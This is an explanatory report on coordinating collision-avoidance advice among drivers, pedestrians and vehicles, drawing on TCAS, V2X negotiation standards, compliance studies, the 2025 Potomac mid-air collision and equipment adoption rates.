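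Under the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, two power-driven vessels that meet head-on both turn to starboard (right) and pass left side to left side. The equivalent rule for pilots works for the same reason. Drivers who meet on a narrow road similarly each pull towards their own edge. If an oncoming car drifts across the centre line, dodging into the lane it has left is risky because its driver may wake up and steer back. A car and a pedestrian usually meet at an angle, so no single rule about turning separates them.

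Such conventions fail when the two sides judge the situation differently. In July 1956 the liners *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* were tracking each other by radar as they approached off the American coast. The *Stockholm*'s officer expected to pass left side to left side and turned right. The *Andrea Doria*'s captain expected to pass right side to right side and turned left, and the ships collided. On the road, a driver and a pedestrian may disagree about whether a crossing gives pedestrians priority, or one driver may wave a pedestrian across when the next driver has not seen them.

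Right of way also has gaps. Where drivers must give way to traffic from the right, four cars that reach a crossroads together must each wait for another. Priority does not help if the person who should give way cannot see the other. In the last seconds before a collision, the person with priority may be the only one who can still act. Under the rules at sea, when two vessels cross, one gives way and the other holds its course and speed, but the second must also act once the first can no longer prevent a collision alone. Attentive drivers do the same when they brake for someone who crosses against a red light.

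### Smart glasses for every road user

The smart-glasses system that Sharma and Claudel proposed would add individual advice to these conventions, but their prototype only shared positions. A phone or small computer estimated a person's position from satellite signals, using motion sensors or a more accurate receiver to improve the estimate. It then sent the position by Bluetooth to Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small screen.

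In the full system, each person's devices would also detect whether they were driving, cycling or walking, and estimate what they intended to do from their gestures and the view from their glasses. Besides suggesting a path, the glasses could show a cue not to turn or accelerate. Sharma and Claudel wanted advice that was quick to compute, suited how each user could move and was easy to understand, but they did not specify which manoeuvres the advice would pair.

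A central computer that chose both instructions would not need the tie-break by address that TCAS uses. The planned reversal of instructions when someone ignores them is harder. If the system tells a pedestrian to wait and lets the car continue, it must allow 1.5 seconds for the pedestrian to react before it can treat the advice as ignored. The driver then needs 2.4 seconds to stop from 50 km/h. The first instruction must therefore come 3.9 seconds before the meeting point, when the pedestrian is still almost 4 metres from the kerb and may not intend to cross. Telling the driver to brake from the start avoids this problem.

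Positioning errors would also limit the advice. Sharma and Claudel put satellite positioning errors at a few metres in the open and more among tall buildings. In the late case above, a difference of only about a metre in position determines whether a pedestrian should keep going or stop.

### How vehicles negotiate

Engineers have gone much further with coordination between vehicles, which they designed mainly for automated ones. In March 2023, the engineering body SAE published a first standard for it, J3186. This standard, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service*, defines messages that vehicles use to agree on a manoeuvre, in addition to the basic messages that give their position and speed. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, set out its own approach in a preparatory study, *TR 103 578* (2024). Leiva Ricart and Domingo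 Mateu still described work on the European standard itself as ongoing in *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (January 2026).

Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, describe a message sequence that follows both bodies' principles. Suppose that car A wants to change lanes on a motorway and car B, just behind in the next lane, is in the way:

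1. Every vehicle broadcasts the path it plans to follow over the next few seconds, at least once a second.
2. A sends a request to B ten times a second. It identifies both cars and the manoeuvre, and gives its start and finish times.
3. If B agrees, it sends a response. A then sends a confirmation, and B reports its status until the manoeuvre ends.
4. B brakes at 2 metres per second squared for one second and then holds its speed, which adds about 9 metres to the gap within five seconds.
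5. A changes lanes once the gap is large enough and the move is still safe.

B refuses by sending its next ordinary message. If A has no agreement after half a second, it drops the request and stays in its lane. In ETSI's study, a refusal or a disturbance by another vehicle likewise ends the attempt, and normal traffic rules then apply. In TCAS, by contrast, a crew that ignores its advisory loses half of the planned separation.

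ETSI also uses right of way to decide which vehicle must adapt when two planned paths conflict. The vehicle with lower priority has to change its path, usually by slowing down. It may ask the other for help, and the other may accept if the burden is small. If two vehicles have an equal right to a gap, the first to announce its intention takes it. Unlike the TCAS tie-break, this rule works only if both vehicles agree on which message came first.

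Two vehicles may also disagree about whether they are in conflict. In ETSI's example, a car joining a motorway accepts coming less than a second from a collision, while the car already on the motorway wants a larger margin. If the conflict persists, both vehicles must fall back on a safe action, typically slowing down, regardless of priority.

The study is similarly cautious about advice from roadside equipment. A roadside unit could ask an oncoming car to leave a gap for a car waiting to turn left. The waiting car would go only after its own sensors had detected the gap, so it would stay safe even if the oncoming car did not comply. ETSI notes that asking vehicles to slow down is unlikely to endanger them, but asking them to drive closer together could. The study also warns that a vehicle outside the agreement may take the gap.

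### What trials and simulations found

Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu tested a negotiated lane change on a proving ground. Their prototype, driven by a motorway pilot system, received another vehicle's request to cut in and slowed to make room. They concluded that standard messages could support such manoeuvres in real time. The test shows that the exchange works between two cooperating vehicles on a closed track.

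The larger results come from simulations of a 5-kilometre, six-lane motorway. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, compared cars that assumed their neighbours would hold a constant speed with cars that knew their neighbours' plans. Knowing the plans raised the share of lane changes that succeeded from 57 to 85 percent in lighter traffic and from 41 to 79 percent in denser traffic. In lighter traffic, most of the gain came from a drop in failed attempts, from 3.1 to 0.7 per vehicle per hour, while successful ones rose only from 4.1 to 4.4.

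These figures are close to the best that sharing plans could achieve, because the simulated cars calculated their neighbours' paths with the same rules that moved the traffic. The remaining failures came mostly from changes in traffic more than 500 metres ahead. The system kept separate negotiations at least 500 metres apart so they would not affect each other. A city street has many crossings and junctions within that distance.

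The standards do not specify which vehicle A should negotiate with. In the multi-target study, Molina-Masegosa and colleagues let A also consider cars farther back. Between 20 and 30 percent of the negotiations then involved the second car behind, about 0.5 percent involved the third, and none involved the fourth. The number of successful lane changes rose almost in proportion.

Conditions may also change after two cars have agreed. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Should End*, let A cancel when it no longer had a reason to change lanes. B then stopped making room, and both carried on as before. This halved the average time vehicles spent in unsuccessful attempts and, in medium to dense traffic, increased successful lane changes by 5 to 7 percent. Cancelling is simpler than a TCAS reversal because the cars do not need a new pair of manoeuvres.

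A success rate of 79 or 85 percent is acceptable only because a failed lane change usually leaves the cars in their own lanes, whereas TCAS coordinates aircraft to prevent a collision that may be seconds away. A negotiated lane change could also take up to eight seconds from the first request, while the driver and the pedestrian at the kerb had 2.4 seconds.

Pedestrians have so far been only a small part of this work. 5GAA, an industry association for cellular vehicle communication, proposed a pedestrian crossing application in *C-V2X Use Cases Volume II* (2020). Its *C-V2X Use Cases and Service Level Requirements* (2025) lists giving way to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users under traffic efficiency. ETSI considers pedestrians harder to predict than vehicles because they can change direction quickly and the street constrains them less. Its study therefore proposes not starting a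 negotiation where there are many pedestrians.

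## Whether drivers and pedestrians follow warnings and advice

Compatible instructions to a driver and a pedestrian work only if both people follow them. Airline pilots are trained and required to follow resolution advisories, yet they report not following about one in nine. Drivers and pedestrians have no such training, and no law requires them to obey an app.

A person may fail to follow an alert because they don't notice it, don't understand what it asks for, don't believe it, or prefer to do something else. If they get past each of these four obstacles nine times in ten, they follow 66 percent of alerts (0.9⁴). When two people must both follow their instructions, both do so only 43 percent of the time.

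### Noticing an alert

StreetBit is a phone app that reminds people to look up before they cross a road. Schwebel, Hasan and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing distracted pedestrian behavior using Bluetooth beacon technology*, tested it with 385 people who regularly crossed one busy junction in Birmingham, Alabama. Small transmitters at the junction let the app detect when a person was about 8 metres from the corner. If the person was using the phone, the app told them to watch the traffic, but it did not detect cars.

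The app recorded 34,923 crossings over three weeks without reminders, three weeks with them and four more weeks without them. People were distracted by their phones in 74 percent of crossings before the reminders, 75 percent while the reminders were in use and 74 percent afterwards.

The reminder's effect differed by type of phone. On Android phones it covered much of the screen until the user dismissed it, while Apple's restrictions allowed only a banner at the top that disappeared after a few seconds. Among people who had been distracted in more than three-quarters of their crossings, the distraction rate on Android fell from 87 to 70 percent, and was still 76 percent after the reminders stopped. On iPhones it fell only from 86 to 85 percent. People picked for a high first measurement tend to score lower the next time, but the iPhone users were picked in the same way and barely changed,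 so the Android reminder probably caused most of the drop.

Android users who had seldom been distracted used their phones more during the reminder phase, and Schwebel and colleagues think these users were curious whether the StreetBit app worked. Afterwards, about three-quarters of all participants said the app had made them think more carefully about crossing, and half said they had changed their behaviour. The recordings show no overall change in behaviour, so surveys of this kind are weak evidence of what people do.

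Headphones also make it harder for pedestrians to follow warnings. *V2P Collision Warnings for Distracted Pedestrians* (Certad, Del Re and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which ten people walked diagonally back and forth across a campus path in Linz, Austria, while answering trivia questions on a phone. A wheeled robot drove along the middle of the path in place of a tram. When a walker stepped in front of it, an operator could ring a tram bell on the robot, send an alarm and a message to the phone, do both, or do nothing.

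Walkers listening to music sped up by 11 percent after a phone alert and by 2 percent without one. Walkers without headphones sped up by 7 to 11 percent whether or not they received an alert, probably because they could hear the robot, whose motor and wheels were about as loud as the bell. The alert therefore only made people wearing headphones react as other walkers did without it. Certad and colleagues left out crossings in which the walker stopped to let the robot pass, but hardly anyone stopped, since they left out at most nine of 228 crossings in total.

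Warnings can also speed up reactions. *Multi-Pedestrian Safety Warning at Urban Intersections Use Case of Digital Twin* (2026) describes a virtual-reality test in which a headset gave spoken and written warnings of approaching traffic. The warnings shortened the average response time by 0.62 seconds for an approaching scooter and 1.11 seconds for an approaching car. A car at 50 km/h travels 15 metres in 1.11 seconds. But every participant did the test without warnings first, so some of the gain may have come from knowing what to expect.

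### Understanding what the alert asks for

In the Linz experiment, the phone alert made walkers with headphones hurry, while the tram bell made them slow down by 4 percent. Neither alert included an instruction to speed up or slow down. When Nie and colleagues surprised volunteers with a virtual car, some ran forward and others stepped back. Either response can be right, but the car's driver needs to know which one to expect. A coordinated system would have to instruct pedestrians to stop or keep going.

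*Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle* reviews research on displays that show pedestrians what a car is about to do, and notes that people needed time to learn abstract signals such as coloured lights. Spoken words avoid this problem, but their timing can still confuse people. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Road-Crossing Guidance Smartphone Application Study Suggests Using Permissive Alerts* summarises an Iowa study of 66 people aged 65 to 84, in which a phone app said "safe to cross" just before a gap in the traffic arrived, while a car was still in front of the person. Some participants could not tell which gap the app meant. The summary suggests highlighting the gap in augmented reality, which overlays images on the wearer's view of the street.

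Neither the Iowa experiments nor the American road trials compared a command such as "step back" or "steer left" with a plain alarm. The closest test of advice compared a signal that it was safe to cross with a warning that it was unsafe.

### "Safe to cross" and "not safe to cross"

*Using Connected Vehicle Technology to Deliver Timely Warnings to Pedestrians* (Plumert and Kearney, 2016) describes a University of Iowa experiment in which 48 students each crossed a virtual one-lane road on foot 20 times. Screens on three sides showed cars traveling at 25 or 35 miles per hour, with gaps of 2.5 to 4.5 seconds between them. A third of the students held a switched-off phone, a third answered text messages, and a third answered messages on a phone that also alerted them to upcoming gaps of at least 4 seconds. For this last group, the phone showed a ten-second countdown in a red box, chimed one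 second before the gap, and turned the box green when the gap arrived.

A year later, Kearney and Plumert repeated the experiment with 47 students and the opposite kind of message (*Do Prohibitive Warnings Improve Road-Crossing Safety for Texting and Non-Texting Pedestrians?*, 2017). The phone sounded an alarm if a student began to cross when the next car was less than 2.5 seconds away.

| Experiment | Group | Average gap taken (seconds) | Crossings ending in a collision | Time spent looking at traffic |
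|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Not texting | 3.72 | 5% | 97% |
| 2016 | Texting | 3.50 | 14% | 46% |
| 2016 | Texting, with "safe" signals | 3.71 | 6% | 24% |
| 2017 | Not texting | 3.56 | 3% | 96% |
| 2017 | Texting | 3.50 | 11% | 60% |
| 2017 | Texting, with "not safe" alarms | 3.68 | 7% | 42% |

Texting students who received "safe" signals collided about as rarely as students who were not texting. However, the groups were small, and the differences in collisions across the three groups were not statistically significant in either experiment.

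The students did not always wait for the signal. The phone approved only gaps of 4.0 or 4.5 seconds, but the students took gaps averaging 3.71 seconds, so at least a fifth of the crossings must have been through gaps that the phone had not approved.

Students almost never turned back when the phone sounded its "not safe" alarm, and they seldom walked faster. The alarm sounded 22 times in 300 crossings, and 62 percent of the students who carried on were hit by a virtual car. Kearney and Plumert suggest that the students may have thought it quicker and safer to finish crossing than to go back, or that the virtual cars didn't frighten them enough.

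The timing supports the first explanation. The students entered the road about 0.7 seconds after the previous car had passed and took 2.1 seconds to cross, so a 2.5-second gap was 0.3 seconds too short. A student who reacted to the alarm one second after entering the road would be almost halfway across, with 0.8 seconds left to cover a distance that normally took 1.1. Walking about 40 percent faster would have been enough, but the alarm included no instruction to hurry.

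The possibility of an alarm may have helped more than the alarm itself. Students in the alarm group waited 8.4 seconds on average before crossing, compared with 5.2 seconds in the other two groups, and chose longer gaps in traffic, although four of the 15 never heard an alarm. They may have wanted to avoid setting it off.

Later work confirmed that pedestrians respond differently to "safe to cross" and "not safe" messages. *Determining the effect of smartphone alerts and warnings on the street-crossing behavior* (Malik, Di Napoli Parr and colleagues, 2021) reported that younger and older adults were very likely to obey "safe to cross", even for gaps shorter than they would normally take, but found "not safe" warnings annoying. In the Iowa study of older people, participants often ignored the warnings, and nearly half of those who received them called the app annoying.

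People seem to follow advice more readily when it lets them do what they already want to do. Paired instructions always tell one person to give way, and that person may be less likely to obey. If the two people do not watch each other, telling both to stop is still safer than pairing instructions, as long as more pedestrians obey "cross" than ignore "wait".

### People who stop looking

One objection to advice is that people will rely on it instead of watching the road, and the Iowa results support this. Texting students who received "safe" signals spent half as much time looking at traffic as texting students who didn't. *Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle* also cites an experiment with videos of traffic, in which phone guidance made people more willing to cross.

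Inattention matters when the system is wrong. In the 2016 experiment, the signals reduced collisions among texting students from 14 to 6 percent of crossings. If every wrong "safe" signal led to a collision, the signals would do more harm than good once about one crossing in 12 involved a wrong one. Keeping errors below that rate seems easy, but the simulator was far more dangerous than a real street. If texting pedestrians on real streets collided once in 100,000 crossings, an invented figure, a wrong signal in about one crossing in 175,000 would cancel the same proportional benefit.

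The comparison also depends on whether people would text without the signals. The signals helped students who were going to text anyway. But if the signals encourage texting by people who would otherwise have watched the traffic, those people get no benefit to offset the errors, since students who weren't texting collided in only 5 percent of crossings.

Designers could approve only very long gaps in traffic, which leave a margin for mistakes, and Malik and colleagues found that this made people more cautious. They could also warn of danger instead of saying when it is safe to cross, because a missed warning leaves a pedestrian who is still watching no worse off. But pedestrians looked less even with the "not safe" alarm, 42 percent of the time compared with 60 percent, and Kearney and Plumert could not explain why. A third option is to block the phone's screen, as StreetBit does on Android,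 so that the pedestrian has less reason to look down.

People who cannot see the traffic give up less by relying on a phone than sighted pedestrians do. In New York, 24 volunteers with vision disabilities tested an app that described the layout of a junction and the state of its pedestrian lights. Twenty felt safer using it, and 23 said they had enough time to cross. They also reported that the app gave wrong locations and orientation and responded slowly, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *NYC Connected Vehicle Pilot Found That 83 Percent of Participants Felt Safer* (2022).

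### Drivers in the American trials

That test was part of a programme in which the US government gave New York City, Tampa and Wyoming a combined $45 million to try out radio messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. New York equipped about 3,000 city vehicles, Tampa about 1,000 cars, and Wyoming about 325 vehicles, roughly half of them heavy trucks. The equipment warned drivers, for example, that the car ahead was braking or that they were about to run a red light, but it did not coordinate their responses.

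Some vehicles in New York and Tampa ran in silent mode, in which the equipment recorded when it would have warned the driver but gave no warning. Trials need silent vehicles for comparison because drivers often react to danger before any warning. Wyoming reported that drivers slowed within three seconds in 85 percent of forward-collision warnings, which tell a driver that the vehicle ahead is dangerously close. It is hard to judge the warnings' effect from that figure without knowing how many drivers would have slowed anyway.

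Results from Tampa suggest that many drivers would respond to warnings. The pilot there assigned two drivers to receive warnings for every one who did not, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Piloting Connected Vehicle Technology in Tampa's Central Business District*. *Drivers' reactions to connected vehicle forward collision warnings* (Kamrani, Concas and colleagues, 2023) found that drivers who received the warning were about 10 percent more likely to react than those who did not. Drivers with a more erratic style, which the researchers used as a sign of aggressiveness, were less likely to react, so the people most likely to need the warning may benefit least from it.

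In New York, the equipment recorded 189,374 events between January and November 2021. Among the uses with published results, speed warnings were the most common, with 40,635 events. When drivers could hear the warning, they slowed to the limit in 47 more cases per 1,000 than in silent mode, or about one extra case in every 21 warnings. They braked by an extra 0.148 metres per second squared on average, which over three seconds reduces speed by only about 1.6 km/h. The extra braking after a red-light warning was similar, at 0.137.

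The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2024) reports that red-light warnings in New York reduced red-light running by 41 percent, and that warnings on curves reduced average speeds by 8.75 miles per hour. The curve result comes from 27 events, too few to be reliable. The briefing also reports that lane-change warnings reduced unsafe lane changes by 46 percent, but the New York evaluators studied those warnings by simulation, so the figure probably doesn't describe what drivers did on the road.

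The trials provide even less evidence about pedestrians. New York's result for warning drivers of someone on a crossing also came from simulation. Tampa planned to connect pedestrians' phones with vehicles but, according to ITS Digest's *Keeping the Green Wave Going*, dropped the idea because the phones' satellite positions were too slow and imprecise for safety warnings. None of the three trials put drivers and pedestrians on the same coordinated system.

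Most drivers in the Tampa pilot also had little chance to get used to the warnings. *Safety Impact Assessment of THEA Connected Vehicle Pilot Safety Applications* (Lam, Chupp and colleagues, 2022) covers more than 800 equipped vehicles from March 2019 to June 2020. About 500 of them never had an alert. The others had 8,073 alerts, but only 508 of those concerned another vehicle, fewer than one per equipped vehicle in 16 months.

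### When drivers stop believing

Drivers surveyed in New York were mostly concerned about too many alerts (46 percent), distraction (45 percent) and false alerts (40 percent), while 38 percent said the alerts helped them drive more safely. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that in Tampa, between 39 and 49 percent of those who answered thought the forward-collision warning had helped them avoid a collision, but most had also received unnecessary warnings that distracted them. Only 13 to 41 people answered the questions about each type of warning.

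Drivers can see at once that some alerts are wrong. In their rules for judging alerts, Lam and colleagues illustrate cases such as a stopped car in the next lane, a car on a bridge above the road, and a pedestrian crossing two blocks away. *Evaluating the Impact of Warning Modalities and False Alarms* (2024) describes how false alerts distract drivers when they sound and, over time, make drivers less responsive to real ones.

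Drivers may learn to ignore even a system that is worth obeying. In the earlier example based on driving in Indianapolis, a car received one unnecessary alert about every 16 hours and about 125 for each useful one. If braking for an unnecessary alert takes six seconds, a driver who always obeys loses about 12 minutes for each collision prevented, which is well worth it. But the useful alert comes only once in about 2,000 hours of driving, or nearly seven years at 300 hours a year, and until then the driver finds every time that braking was unnecessary.

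Pilots must follow an RA before judging whether it is right, whereas a driver who hears a warning usually looks up and brakes only if a hazard is visible. That is sensible when the driver can see the hazard, because the warning only needs to make the driver look. When a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked van, the driver must trust the system. Advice would help most in those cases, but drivers who have learned to check each alert by eye will be least inclined to follow it.

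### The pedestrian who knows that cars will stop

A person may understand and believe an instruction and still gain by ignoring it, as in the game of chicken. In the table, a driver who stops loses six seconds, and a pedestrian who lets a car pass loses three. If both stop, each loses two more seconds while they work out who goes first.

| | Driver keeps going | Driver stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian waits** | Pedestrian loses 3 seconds, driver loses 0 | Pedestrian loses 5 seconds, driver loses 8 |
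| **Pedestrian crosses** | Collision | Pedestrian loses 0 seconds, driver loses 6 |

A pedestrian or driver who is sure that the other will give way does better by going ahead, whatever the system advises.

In 2018, the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball applied this reasoning to driverless cars. He argued that if the cars always stop for people, pedestrians will learn to walk out in front of them, and the cars will move slowly in busy streets. The same year, Charles Fox, Fanta Camara and colleagues modelled a car and a pedestrian approaching each other step by step, each able to slow down or carry on. They concluded that a car certain to yield would lose every time, so it needed a small chance of not yielding.

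Pedestrians are much less tempted to cross instead of waiting when a human driver has to obey the advice. Let f be the probability that the driver fails to stop, and let C be the harm of a collision to the pedestrian, measured as the number of seconds they would give up to avoid it. A pedestrian who crosses loses the equivalent of f × C seconds on average, while one who waits loses about 5 seconds if the driver usually stops. Crossing is therefore better only if f is less than about 5 ÷ C. If a pedestrian would give up 12 days, or about a million seconds, to avoid being hit, the driver must fail to stop less than once in 200,000 encounters. No one could expect human drivers following an app to be that reliable, although a pedestrian who watches the car slow down can be much surer that it will stop.

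The reversal that Sharma and Claudel planned for their smart glasses would bring the temptation back, because the system would tell the driver to brake for any pedestrian who ignored "wait". It would have to, since the car would otherwise hit the pedestrian.

Designers could reduce the gain from ignoring the advice by alternating who gives way or by keeping waits short. Police could also fine people who walk out against it, as some countries do for crossing on a red light, but the law would have to recognise the advice. A pedestrian who exploits a car that stops delays its driver by only a few seconds. The more serious danger is that pedestrians get used to cars that stop and then step out in front of one without the equipment.

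### Who is responsible for the advice

In aviation, the rules settle most questions of responsibility in advance, because a resolution advisory (RA) overrides the controller's instruction. The aircraft's recorders show what TCAS advised and what the pilots did.

On the road, the driver normally remains responsible. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. This rule suits warnings, which leave the decision to the driver, better than it suits advice. If a driver obeys an instruction to swerve and hits a cyclist the system had not detected, the manufacturer could argue that the driver was in control, and the driver could reply that there was no time to check.

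A "safe to cross" message raises the same problem for pedestrians. People in the Iowa studies obeyed it even for gaps they would not have chosen, so a wrong message would cause the crossing. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive counts software as a product, which makes it easier to claim compensation from the developer of a defective app. Correct advice can also put a pedestrian in danger if the system tells the pedestrian to cross and a driver to stop, and the driver ignores it. The driver is at fault, but the pedestrian would have been safe without the advice.

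Courts would also have to decide how to treat drivers who ignore alerts. A record that a driver received a "brake" alert two seconds before a collision and did nothing would be strong evidence of negligence, even if the previous hundred alerts had been false. Drivers who knew this might obey every alert, including those that could cause a rear-end collision, or switch the system off. New York's trial altered its event data to protect drivers' privacy, which also made the data harder to use against them. Airlines can review how their crews responded to an RA and retrain them, but private drivers and pedestrians have no employer to do this.

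## Who carries the equipment and whether its messages can be trusted

Even if drivers and pedestrians were willing to follow advice, a system could coordinate their instructions only if both carried the equipment. The instructions would be safe only if the equipment exchanged accurate positions and movements.

Airlines could adopt TCAS without waiting for one another, because other aircraft already carried the transponders it needs. In simulations, TCAS cuts the risk of collision about eightfold when one of the two aircraft has it and about 62-fold when both do. But TCAS does not always give an instruction about an aircraft it detects.

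### The Washington collision of 29 January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three in the helicopter died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the flights in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

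The jet was approaching from the south when the controller asked its crew to land on a different runway, which took it over the river. The helicopter was flying south along the river on a published route with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. When the controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet, they said they had it in sight and would keep clear by eye. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away in the dark, one of five aircraft approaching from the south.

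Nineteen seconds before the collision, the jet's TCAS announced "traffic, traffic". The aircraft were about one nautical mile apart and closing at about 200 knots. The jet was 448 feet above the ground, and TCAS blocks every resolution advisory below about 900 feet during a descent, so it gave no instruction. The airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and these two were busy turning towards the runway. Two seconds after the announcement, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a helicopter pilot was pressing the transmit switch, which blocked part of the message. The jet's crew pulled the nose up just over a second before the impact, at about 300 feet.

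The limit on low-altitude RAs dates from a time when aircraft waiting on the ground to take off set off RAs in aircraft that were landing. Mode S transponders now report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had lowered the limit. For the NTSB, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with other equipment and other limits:

| Equipment | Risk of a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|
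| TCAS II on the jet, with today's limit | Baseline |
| TCAS II on the jet, with RAs down to 300 feet | More than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with RAs down to 300 feet | More than 90% lower |
| TCAS II on the jet with today's limit, and ACAS Xr on the helicopter | More than 50% lower |

The simulated pilots obeyed every RA after five seconds. Real crews often don't, so the true reductions would probably be smaller. Lower limits could also bring back unnecessary RAs during landing, and the NTSB asked the FAA to study whether lower limits would be safe before requiring them.

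The helicopter's transponder answered the jet's TCAS, but the helicopter was not broadcasting its position by ADS-B. American rules have required most aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast since 2020 but exempt sensitive government missions, and the Army counted this training flight as one. FAA data contained no ADS-B signal from the helicopter in the previous two years, so it might not have been able to broadcast anyway. Its transponder had also sometimes sent a wrong aircraft address since at least October 2023.

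The NTSB concluded that the helicopter's missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident, because the jet had no ADS-B In, the equipment that receives such broadcasts. With it, the jet's crew would have heard "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision and a second alert 35 seconds before. The alerts would have worked without the helicopter's broadcast because ground stations retransmit the positions of aircraft that radar can track. The helicopter had no TCAS. Its pilots carried tablets that could have displayed an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but they were probably not looking at them, and their helmets could not play the sound.

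### The law on ADS-B In

The rules required aircraft to send ADS-B messages but not to receive them, and Congress spent most of 2026 negotiating how to close that gap. The Senate had unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed a different bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. By 18 November, lawmakers had agreed to require receiving equipment, known as ADS-B In, as Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, but they were still arguing about military aircraft.

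Congressional negotiators announced a complete agreement on the ROTOR Act on 7 December. Every aircraft that must broadcast its position would also have to receive other aircraft's positions by 31 December 2031, according to Walsh's *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026). Routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer qualify for the military exemption. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) adds that government auditors would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final text. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that it would probably become part of a larger year-end bill.

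American Airlines had already fitted ADS-B In to more than 300 of its Airbus A321s. The head of Acron Technologies, which supplies the equipment, said in *US-Fluggesellschaften rüsten Flugzeuge mit Anti-Kollisionssystem nach* (2026) that he was in talks with most other US airlines, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, has said that the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had carried ADS-B In. In its report, the NTSB concluded only that the extra information could have let the jet's crew act earlier. ADS-B In alerts show pilots where traffic is, not what to do, so the crews would still have had to choose compatible manoeuvres. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to require ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace once its standard is complete. The bill calls only for an FAA plan to advance ACAS X.

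Equipment would not have fixed the underlying layout of the route and runway. AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reports that a National Academies committee found that a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude had at most 75 feet of vertical clearance from a jet landing on that runway. Crews check their altimeters only to within the same 75 feet.

### False and forged signals

On 1 March 2025, a month after the collision near Reagan National, several crews approaching the airport received false RAs about aircraft that were not there. Senator Ted Cruz blamed interference from counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service and the Navy were testing, and FlightGlobal reported that the acting head of the FAA confirmed his account at a hearing. The Secret Service denied testing on that date, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. In a later letter, House Transportation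 Committee Democrats wrote that the FAA had found the Secret Service operating its system outside the limits the two agencies had agreed on. They counted 10 RAs and three abandoned landings, according to the trade site C-UAS Hub.

Nobody seems to have intended those alerts, but researchers have shown that an attacker could cause them. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that forged signals could make TCAS issue an RA against a nonexistent aircraft, and that another weakness could stop it issuing RAs at all. The researchers had demonstrated this in a laboratory, and CISA judged an attack outside one unlikely because it would need very specific conditions.

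TCAS relies on the other aircraft for less information than a road system would, because it measures distance itself and needs the other aircraft mainly to report its altitude. ADS-B broadcasts contain a position that the sender has calculated and the receiver cannot check directly. ACAS X therefore compares each broadcast with the replies to its own interrogations. If the two disagree, it bases its advisories on the replies.

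### Why half-equipped roads protect few people

Most proposals for road advisories rely on V2X, which is radio messaging between vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users. Sending V2X messages to a car that cannot receive them gives no protection, so the first buyer gets none. If a share p of road users has the equipment and it is spread evenly, both sides have it in p² of encounters. A device that works alone, as TCAS does against any aircraft with a suitable transponder, needs only one side to carry it. At least one side does in 1 − (1 − p)² of encounters.

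| Share of road users with the equipment | Both sides have it | At least one side has it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 30% | 9% | 51% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 70% | 49% | 91% |
| 90% | 81% | 99% |

An encounter can be coordinated only if both parties have the equipment, so seven in ten road users must buy it before about half of encounters can be coordinated. For encounters between cars and pedestrians, the share is the fraction of cars equipped multiplied by the fraction of pedestrians equipped. If half of cars and a tenth of pedestrians had the equipment, 5 percent of their encounters could be coordinated.

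Coordinated encounters are slightly more common when the equipment is concentrated in some areas. Suppose that half of all traffic is in cities where 50 percent of vehicles have the equipment, the other half is in places where 10 percent do, and vehicles meet only others from their own area. The average is still 30 percent, but 13 percent of encounters can be coordinated, compared with 9 percent if the equipment were spread evenly. Incompatible radios lower the share. If 30 percent of cars have V2X but half of those use one type of radio and half another, only 4.5 percent of encounters can be coordinated.

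Roadside equipment, such as a camera at a junction, can detect pedestrians who carry no device and broadcast their positions to passing cars, much as ground stations retransmit the positions of aircraft that do not broadcast. Only the car then needs equipment, so the share of encounters covered at that junction is p instead of p², but the system can advise only the driver.

### V2X in the United States

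A legal requirement is the quickest way to raise p, and the United States came close to imposing one. In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates radio frequencies, reserved 75 megahertz around 5.9 GHz for road safety. In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, proposed that every new car and light truck broadcast its position, speed and heading up to ten times a second. The agency estimated that warnings at junctions and during left turns alone would save roughly 1,000 to 1,400 lives a year once the whole fleet had the equipment.

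The proposal stalled, partly because the industry disagreed about which radio to use. DSRC was based on Wi-Fi and C-V2X on mobile phone technology, and neither could receive the other's messages. Carmakers had also barely used the reserved frequencies. In November 2020 the FCC gave 45 of the 75 megahertz to Wi-Fi and similar uses and assigned the remaining 30 to C-V2X. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022. NHTSA formally withdrew its proposal in November 2023, and a year later the FCC adopted final rules for C-V2X that gave DSRC operators about two years to stop using it.

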